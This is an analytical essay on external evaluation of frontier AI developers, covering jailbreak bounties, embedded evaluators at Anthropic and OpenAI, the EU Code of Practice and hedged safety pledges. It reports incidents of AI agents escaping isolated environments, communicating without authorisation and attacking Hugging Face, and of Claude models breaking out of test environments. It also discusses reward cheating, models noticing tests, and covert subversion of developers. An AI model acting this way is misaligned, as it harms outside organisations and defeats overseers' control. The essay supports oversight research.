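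The second protection probably matters more from day to day, since a company can close an account far more easily than it can win a lawsuit. It is also harder to provide, because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, and a company that waited for proof might leave a dangerous user online. Outside vetting would reduce this risk, but it would favour people with university posts over the hobbyists who do well in bounties.

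OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The proposal welcomed this but noted that the protection's scope remained unclear.

Longpre and a larger group went further in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a system for passing reports to everyone affected. The last proposal addresses a problem that single-company bounties can't solve. A technique that works on one developer's model may work on others, but a participant bound by a non-disclosure agreement can't warn the other developers without permission.

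The companies have made more progress on a common way to rate jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and promised to notify the US government of significant ones, but it did not promise to notify rival developers.

In its draft of the scale, Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four criteria. On one of them, discoverability, a technique that is already public scores highest and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also means that publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score, which gives companies another argument for secrecy.

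The scale could also change how companies describe their results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top band of the draft scale, so if Anthropic was using the term in that sense, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks in the "high" band below.

Anthropic allows much less secrecy about flaws in other people's software. From January 2027, it will publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It argues that other people with AI models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. Its jailbreak bounty has no such deadline. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary bugs because a developer may block one version of a technique and leave others working, so publishing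 the full method could do lasting harm. That is a good reason to withhold instructions, but a much weaker reason to stop testers from saying that they found a serious jailbreak and how long the company took to fix it.

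## Evaluators working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Besides seeing what a model writes, which is all that participants in a jailbreak bounty see, they can study how the company trains its models, how those models behave before release and what worries its staff. Anthropic gave a team from METR this kind of access in October 2026. OpenAI also promised such access, but the agreements it announced in November are much narrower.

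On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in slowing AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that day that his company would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

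GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after the two pledges, argues for placing evaluators inside companies. Outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, it argues, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends that companies start with three areas: how they monitor their internal AI agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned.

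### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best example so far of an incident that outsiders could study only from inside OpenAI. The agents escaped from an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face over several days. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, hundreds of agents eventually joined in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went into OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved.

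Someone testing ChatGPT would probably have missed the tendency of OpenAI's agents to compromise infrastructure. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that this tendency fell more than 100-fold when the agents ran in the production ChatGPT setup. If the agents did this in 2% of internal runs, for example, the rate in the product would be below 0.02%, and a tester who ran the product 1,000 times would have a better than 80% chance of never seeing it.

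An investigator inside the company can examine internal runs directly. METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts of the agents' actions, interviewing employees, and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Training conditions matter because a company can fix the vulnerability an agent used to escape and still train its next model in a way that rewards looking for another.

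The investigation also had weaknesses. The team was initially given two days on site, which grew to six after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three team members, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

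Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, does not regard the result as a complete study, which is fair. But the public still got an outside account of an incident inside a developer's systems, and more time on site would have addressed at least some of the account's faults.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. Infobae reports that the company gives the six METR employees hardware, offices and access to internal systems, and lets its staff share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

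Employees' permission to speak freely may be more useful to an evaluator than the hardware. An employee might mention over lunch that a monitoring system produces too many alerts for anyone to read, and the evaluator would then know to look at it.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it has defined in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

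These terms are far better than those a bounty participant gets. If METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed a serious type of misbehaviour, it could publish that conclusion even if Anthropic removed the details. How much METR can publish still depends a good deal on how narrow the categories of removable information are. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and METR would need that information to explain, say, why a model is improving so fast.

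Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, since in both cases people working inside the company may notice problems before they harm the public. It is weaker for authority, because a bank must admit its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### Three tiers of access

METR's terms are the most generous of three levels that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators:

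- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- At the third, they have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those at the second.

SecureBio is at the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and has already published its pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

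Starting a new evaluator on a small task makes some sense. A careless report on biological weapons could do real damage, but the second tier already lets Anthropic redact dangerous details, so that danger doesn't explain why SecureBio should need permission to publish at all. With a right of approval, Anthropic could also withhold a finding that was merely embarrassing, though there is no sign that it has done this to SecureBio.

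Faculty's position is less clear. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the work that Anthropic announced in September as its first embedded evaluation partnership. The work is to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. NPR reported at the time that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access. By mid-October, however, METR was the only evaluator at the third tier, and Reuters gave no tier for Faculty. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty's evaluators seem not to have had employee-like access by then.

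### Accenture's two roles

Accenture also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, the company it is supposed to evaluate. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, the two firms run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations, but it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

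The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet this condition, because its consultants sell Claude to clients and a damning report on Claude would make that harder. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the conflict.

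Anthropic could still say that Accenture passes the test of independence Anthropic gave in its October post, which was that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large firm and could survive the loss of Anthropic's business, so it may not be dependent in that sense. I think the open letter has the better rule, because a firm can want to keep a client without depending on it.

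METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it relies on the companies for access to unreleased models. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means their careers have crossed with those of the people they assess. Total separation may not be possible in such a small field, but evaluators can disclose their ties, and METR has disclosed much more than the press releases about Accenture did.

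### The dispute over publication

The week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies worried that the findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations, which fits the terms it then gave METR.

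METR had published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before the announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For research on unreleased models, METR said evaluators would ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

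Each proposal addresses a specific way a company could weaken an assessment without forbidding it. An employee may not admit to a problem while a manager is listening. A report on a model's risks is much less useful once the company has replaced the model. Readers who don't know what an evaluator couldn't examine may be reassured when the report doesn't mention a danger.

The companies have good reason to worry about secrets, because the same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence of risk. For example, a training method that doubles the speed of progress leaves the public less time to prepare safeguards, but describing it would help careless competitors.

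An evaluator might also leak something by accident or have it stolen. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and that its measures are mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. GovAI argues that embedding can make access more secure. This is plausible, because an evaluator who works on a company laptop in the company's office does not need to take away a copy of the model or the company's documents. But embedding does not settle what the evaluator may deliberately publish.

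### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's work on research speed at Anthropic illustrates the dispute. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. The team saw benchmark results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with a lot of uncertainty. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building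 AI* (2026) that the estimate of the pace falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies.

Inside access helped METR find evidence and recognize when to discount it. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, a figure that could have badly misled an outsider who heard it without context. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

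Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, a much wider right than it has under the October terms. It used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence.

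This study did not come out of the embedded arrangement, although it appeared three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate and had begun well before, according to ETV Bharat. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the study. The study is therefore only indirect evidence of what the embedded team will be able to do or publish. METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models broke out of test environments and got into other organisations' systems. It is unclear whether METR had published anything under the October terms by December.

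### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI was still settling terms with evaluators in October. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and on the assessors' own terms, which the blogger thezvi sets out at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

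| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI picks which staff it can speak to; restrictions on publishing what they say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | One training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
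| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer's system rewards it for success. This form of training is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run and will have access to versions of the model saved during training, records of its attempts and the results of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

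Apollo's assessment, the most clearly structured, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Claims like the third are useful because a single transcript could refute them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already recommended that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, so OpenAI did not simply impose the narrow focus.

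The rules on talking to staff are harder to defend. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo couldn't repeat the claim, but it could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. It is reasonable to protect OpenAI against mistaken gossip in this way, but the requirement to inform the company first may well discourage an engineer from reporting something awkward.

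OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. As written, these terms are fairly close to METR's publication terms at Anthropic, and they are the best part of the agreement.

Goodfire does a different kind of work. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to make safety improvements. This is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where an outsider helps the developer do its own work. It may be very valuable, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire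 for more than $5 billion.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Employees of a technology company can usually message most colleagues and read much of what they write to each other. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could use OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees at all. Lama Ahmad, who leads assurance work at OpenAI, described the arrangements as "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, which may be accurate but is different from what Altman had promised.

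OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A company that has just had agents break out of its systems might sensibly begin with pilots, and four organisations with different skills may notice things that one would miss. These are good reasons to start small, but Altman could have given them in September, when he made the pledge without any such qualification.

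OpenAI also presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator of a company's controls. The agreements plausibly meet that weaker standard. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. None of their tasks centres on the security controls and permissions of internal agents either, which is one of GovAI's three priorities and the area where OpenAI's defences failed before the Hugging Face attack.

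Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn. All three had been closely involved with the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was the technical point of contact for the outside investigators. The ostensible reason for the dismissals was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, but OpenAI disputes that link.

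Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more. The published terms support their main complaint, though people who have just lost their jobs have reason to be angry with their employer. The public record doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, even one OpenAI has approved.

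### Google, Meta and xAI

It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI had hosted embedded evaluators by December 2026. All three had signed the White House accord, which doesn't require an evaluator to work inside the company.

Google and Meta had shown at least some willingness to give outside evaluators access before the September pledges. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, with access to the models' chain of thought, and review non-public evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside an AI company. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could choose which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report but had no editorial control over the rest, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The joint exercise gave METR far less than an employee's everyday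 view of any of the four companies.

Even willing companies may find it hard to get evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent problems. Doing this at all six companies that signed the accord, with as many people at each as METR now has at Anthropic, would take 36 people with rare skills, not counting those who test models from outside.

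## Which terms of access the norms specify

None of the main industry-written norms specifies which version of a model an outside tester receives, whether the model's safeguards are off, or whether the tester can read its reasoning. The few terms they do include mostly concern reading documents and publishing opinions about them. The EU's Code of Practice and a proposal for graded audits, both written by people outside the companies, contain much more precise terms.

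### Nine terms of access

A norm on external testing could specify at least nine terms, and each affects what a test can show:

- Timing relative to release. If the test comes first, the developer can still fix the model or hold it back.
- Length of testing. The first few days often reveal more about faults in the test than about the model. A tester who has to stop then may report a low score that a broken tool caused.
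- Model version. Further training changes a model, and so can a new system prompt, tool or filter setting. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the second problem configuration drift: the audit was accurate, but the product has since changed.
- State of the safeguards. Tests of ability usually need them off, while tests of the safeguards need them on.
- Visible reasoning. If a model's reasoning shows that it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will treat customers.
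- Documents and staff. A tester who sees only the flagship product can't know that employees use another model with wider permissions.
- Computing resources. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 2% of independent attempts. A tester who can afford 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a success, and one who can afford 200 has a 98% chance.
- Right to publish. If only the company can publish, the public is more likely to hear about reassuring results than alarming ones.
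- Use of findings. Without a duty to respond, a developer can receive a serious warning and release the model without explaining why.

### What the industry texts specify

In the table, "specified" means that the text is firm enough for an informed outsider to tell whether the company kept to it. "Left" means that the text mentions the term but leaves the details to the company. A dash means that the text doesn't mention the term in connection with outside testers or reviewers. The last row of norms covers the terms Anthropic gave METR in October 2026.

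| Norm | Timing | Length | Version | Safeguards | Reasoning | Documents and staff | Computing | Publishing | Use of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Left | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Left |
| Seoul, 2024 | Left | – | – | – | – | Left | – | – | Left |
| Frontier Model Forum report, 2025 | Left | Left | Left | Left | – | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Anthropic policy 3.4 | Left | Specified | – | – | – | Specified | – | Specified | Left |
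| OpenAI framework 2 | Left | – | – | Left | – | Left | – | – | Left |
| Google DeepMind framework 3.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Left |
| White House accord, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Specified |
| Anthropic's top tier, 2026 | Left | – | Left | Left | Left | Specified | Left | Specified | – |
| Texts that specify the term | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

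Of the 72 entries, 6 are specified, 25 are left to the company and 41 are not mentioned. Anthropic's two texts account for 5 of the 6. No text specifies timing, version, safeguards, reasoning or computing resources, which together determine most of what a hands-on test can find.

Even the specified entries are weaker than they appear. Anthropic's policy covers reviewers who read a Risk Report but doesn't require a review of every report. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's comments within 30 days, so the specified length is a deadline for the reviewer, not a guaranteed minimum.

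The top tier is the hardest to score. METR gets roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. That probably includes unreleased models and their reasoning, but the published terms don't list these separately. Counting the comparison with staff as a specification would raise the total from 6 to 11, but it would make no difference to evaluators at other companies or on Anthropic's lower tiers.

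The Frontier Model Forum mentions eight of the nine terms but specifies none. It mentions computing resources and rules for sharing findings only in its list of areas for continued work. By contrast, the 2026 accord gives the auditor no particular access but requires the company to remedy what the auditor finds.

The Seoul entry for documents relies on a generous reading of the text. In AGORA's copy, companies should share with "trusted actors" the details they can't publish, and those actors may or may not include an evaluator.

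Companies have sometimes given testers much more than these texts promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) collected the terms that several developers gave, partly from their own survey answers:

- OpenAI gave evaluators of GPT-5 early versions and the final launch candidate. At least one could use a version without training to avoid harm. The longest continuous access was between two and three weeks.
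- Google DeepMind let at least one evaluator test a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off, though only through prompts and answers. The longest access was between three and five weeks.
- xAI reported giving access for more than five weeks, including to a model without training to avoid harm.

These are the best terms any evaluator received, so others may have had less access. They show that developers can provide such access when they want to. But a company that gave an evaluator three weeks with one model has not promised the same for the next. SecureBio later got less than a week with OpenAI's Astra.

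### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act.

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies. Systemic risk covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Among the industry texts, only the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments make outside testing the default. Both specify external red teaming, but neither sets a minimum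 amount of it.

The Code also sets out what the evaluators should get:

- Model access, which "as appropriate" includes visible reasoning, the model's internal states and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results.
- Enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most of them.
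- A computing budget that allows long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. This protects the evaluator and also keeps the test useful, because a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would then mean very little.

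Before placing the model on the EU market, the company must prepare a report describing the access that outside evaluators had, and whether and how their input affected the decision to go ahead. The regulator, the EU's AI Office, receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The office can accept a full report up to 15 business days late if the company has already submitted an interim one and the office thinks it is acting in good faith.

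The Code's terms for access are firmer after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, including the reasoning of each where it is available. They must not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not using their findings to make threats. A company can delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days after learning of it, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

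These rules closely resemble the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024, since they protect against account suspensions as well as lawsuits. However, they protect only evaluators the company has accepted under its published criteria, so a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak is not automatically covered.

By the table's test, the Code specifies six of the nine terms: timing, version, safeguards, reasoning, publishing and the use of findings. Four of these are firm only after release. Before then, the company has some discretion over the version, safeguards and reasoning an evaluator gets, and confidentiality agreements can restrict what the evaluator publishes. The Code leaves length, documents and computing resources to the company, but it gives the AI Office a much clearer idea of what to expect.

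### The two exemptions

The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must be no other known difference or reasonable ground for expecting a material increase in risk.

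Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a biology benchmark and 50 on a cybersecurity benchmark. A cheaper model that scores 55 and 45 could qualify for the exemption, while a new flagship that scores 80 and 75 almost certainly could not. The exemption spares companies from repeating expensive tests on weaker products, which is sensible because evaluators are few.

However, a reference model can be one that went on sale before the Code came out in July 2025, even if no outsider tested it. A company could therefore release a model without outside testing because it resembles another untested model. By late 2026 this mattered less for flagship models, since the best models were far more capable than those of mid-2025.

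The second exemption applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exemption in its report. The European Commission's text doesn't specify whether a search counts if evaluators turned the company down because of its terms, such as a ban on publishing. A company could therefore offer unattractive terms and use the refusals to claim the exemption.

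### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released its AEF-1 standard at a launch in San Diego. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, speakers at the launch came from organisations including Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI. Unlike the EU Code, which binds developers, the standard binds the evaluators who adopt it.

AEF-1 adds a benchmark for testing time and disclosures that show when an evaluator worked under worse conditions. The industry texts have neither. The benchmark is 20 business days, the same as in the EU Code. Without SecureBio's disclosure, a reader of its Astra results might have assumed that SecureBio had enough time.

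Disclosure works only if it embarrasses the developer or makes readers discount the results. An evaluator could refuse to test on poor terms, but the company might then choose a less demanding evaluator. Even Transluce, which helped launch the standard, agreed in November 2026 not to publish any results about models used only inside OpenAI.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from how confident an auditor should be and works back to the access this requires. Its four levels are cumulative:

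- AAL-1, limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor gets several versions of a model, can see its reasoning and word probabilities, and can turn the safety filters on and off. The auditor still takes most of the company's statements on trust, and would probably miss an ability that takes sophisticated methods to bring out.
- AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor also gets deeper technical access, samples of training logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but not a sustained cover-up.
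- AAL-3, high assurance, takes years. The auditor can inspect every model's internal workings and has the authority to examine any part of the company. This should reveal most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring itself.
- AAL-4, very high assurance, never stops. Several independent teams make surprise inspections and check the hardware for tampering. It is meant to hold up even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors, and might one day serve to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

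Even AAL-1 specifies the length of testing, the model versions an auditor gets, control over the filters, and access to the model's reasoning. The paper describes this level as the highest reached in practice as of early 2026 and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI. So the industry could have written down terms it was already meeting in its best tests.

The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies nearest the frontier and estimates that it could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment in common methods and protection for trade secrets. METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to this level. It is much broader than AAL-1, but METR can't see the model's architecture and lacks an AAL-3 auditor's authority to examine whatever it chooses. The paper describes the two highest levels as infeasible for now.

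The paper also proposes that if a company withholds access to something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Under the industry texts, a refusal usually has no consequence for the developer, and the evaluator has to explain the gap.

Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from wider access. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain. Anthropic alone expects to invest far more than that in AI safety, so cost is unlikely to explain why the industry texts specify so little.

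### Whether developers have good reasons to leave terms open

Developers give three main reasons for not setting fixed terms of access: security, trade secrets and the different needs of different tests. Each is a good reason for flexibility on some terms.

Security matters most for models without safeguards, models' internal workings and, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, documents about how the safeguards work. A norm can provide for access but restrict how evaluators use it, for example by requiring them to work on the company's premises.

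More elaborate protection is less ready for use. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes trials of secure hardware that protects the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part, but the trials covered only small systems that were not in production. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, also treat protecting both sides as a requirement for remote evaluation. A developer could reasonably insist on site visits until such methods are ready for a frontier model.

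Trade secrets are a reason to limit an evaluator's access to documents, staff and technical details of the model. The risk grows when rivals share an evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with METR, because something METR learns at one company could influence what it asks or says at the other. The risk justifies confidentiality agreements and narrow redactions, but not a right to block a whole report, since an evaluator can usually say that a model helped with a weapon without revealing how the company trained the model.

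Tests differ in what they need. A document reviewer needs hardly any computing power, while someone testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack may need a great deal. This is a fair argument against one fixed length or budget for every test, but a much weaker one against a default that a company can depart from if it explains why, such as the EU Code's 20 business days.

A fourth consideration, the launch date, probably matters at least as much. If a developer finishes a model one week before its planned launch, 20 business days of testing on the final version would delay the launch by about three weeks. Testing an earlier version avoids the delay, but the results may not apply to the product. A norm could reduce this problem by requiring several weeks of testing on earlier versions and a short check of the final one. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, supplying both earlier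 versions and the final one.

Most of the texts specify little about what a developer must do with an evaluator's findings, and none of these considerations explains why. A developer could promise to answer the evaluator's main findings in writing before release. This would disclose no trade secrets if the developer shared the answer only with the evaluator. It would suit biology and cyber tests equally well, and would take a few days of staff time.

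## How hedged wording limits a pledge

When a term of access is left open in a norm, the usual means is a hedge, wording that lets the company decide whether, when or how a promise applies. If a developer promises testing "as appropriate" and arranges none, it can reply that none was appropriate, and people outside the company will struggle to prove otherwise. A breach is easier to show when the promise is specific, as when a developer promises an outside tester ten days and gives five.

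### Six kinds of hedge

| Hedge | Example | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "as appropriate" (Seoul, paragraph I) | When the promise applies |
| Weak verb | "may be updated if deemed necessary" (Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0) | Whether to act |
| Narrow scope | "more powerful than the current industry frontier" (White House, July 2023) | Which models count |
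| Optional existence | "if at all" (Seoul, paragraph VIII) | Whether there is anything to describe |
| Confidentiality exception | "responsible to publicly disclose" (White House, July 2023) | What the public learns |
| Revision clause | "may evolve in the future" (Seoul, preamble) | How long the promise lasts |

A company can remove a promise by changing a verb, even if the text still covers the same subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and compared successive versions of two of them. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to having external red teams test its safeguards. The August version replaced that commitment with a statement that xAI "may" give vetted red teams unredacted copies of its publications.

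Laws use the same verbs with a more settled meaning. In the EU's AI Act, according to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), "shall" mainly introduces obligations and "may" introduces permissions. A legal permission matters because someone might otherwise have no right to act. But a company doesn't need permission to have its own model tested, so "may" in its safety framework adds nothing to what it could already do.

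Conditions usually depend on the company's own judgement, but some depend on what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by comparing its added risk with that of competitors. If one developer lowers its safeguards, such promises weaken at other companies, even though their wording stays the same. Companies have a reason to include these conditions, since fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

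The revision clause in the Seoul commitments is easier to check than most hedges because, in AGORA's copy, companies that change their approach promise to give their reasons in public updates. xAI and Google both signed, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes that weakened the two companies' frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with the promise. Anthropic also weakened its policy in February 2026, but it published its reasons at length.

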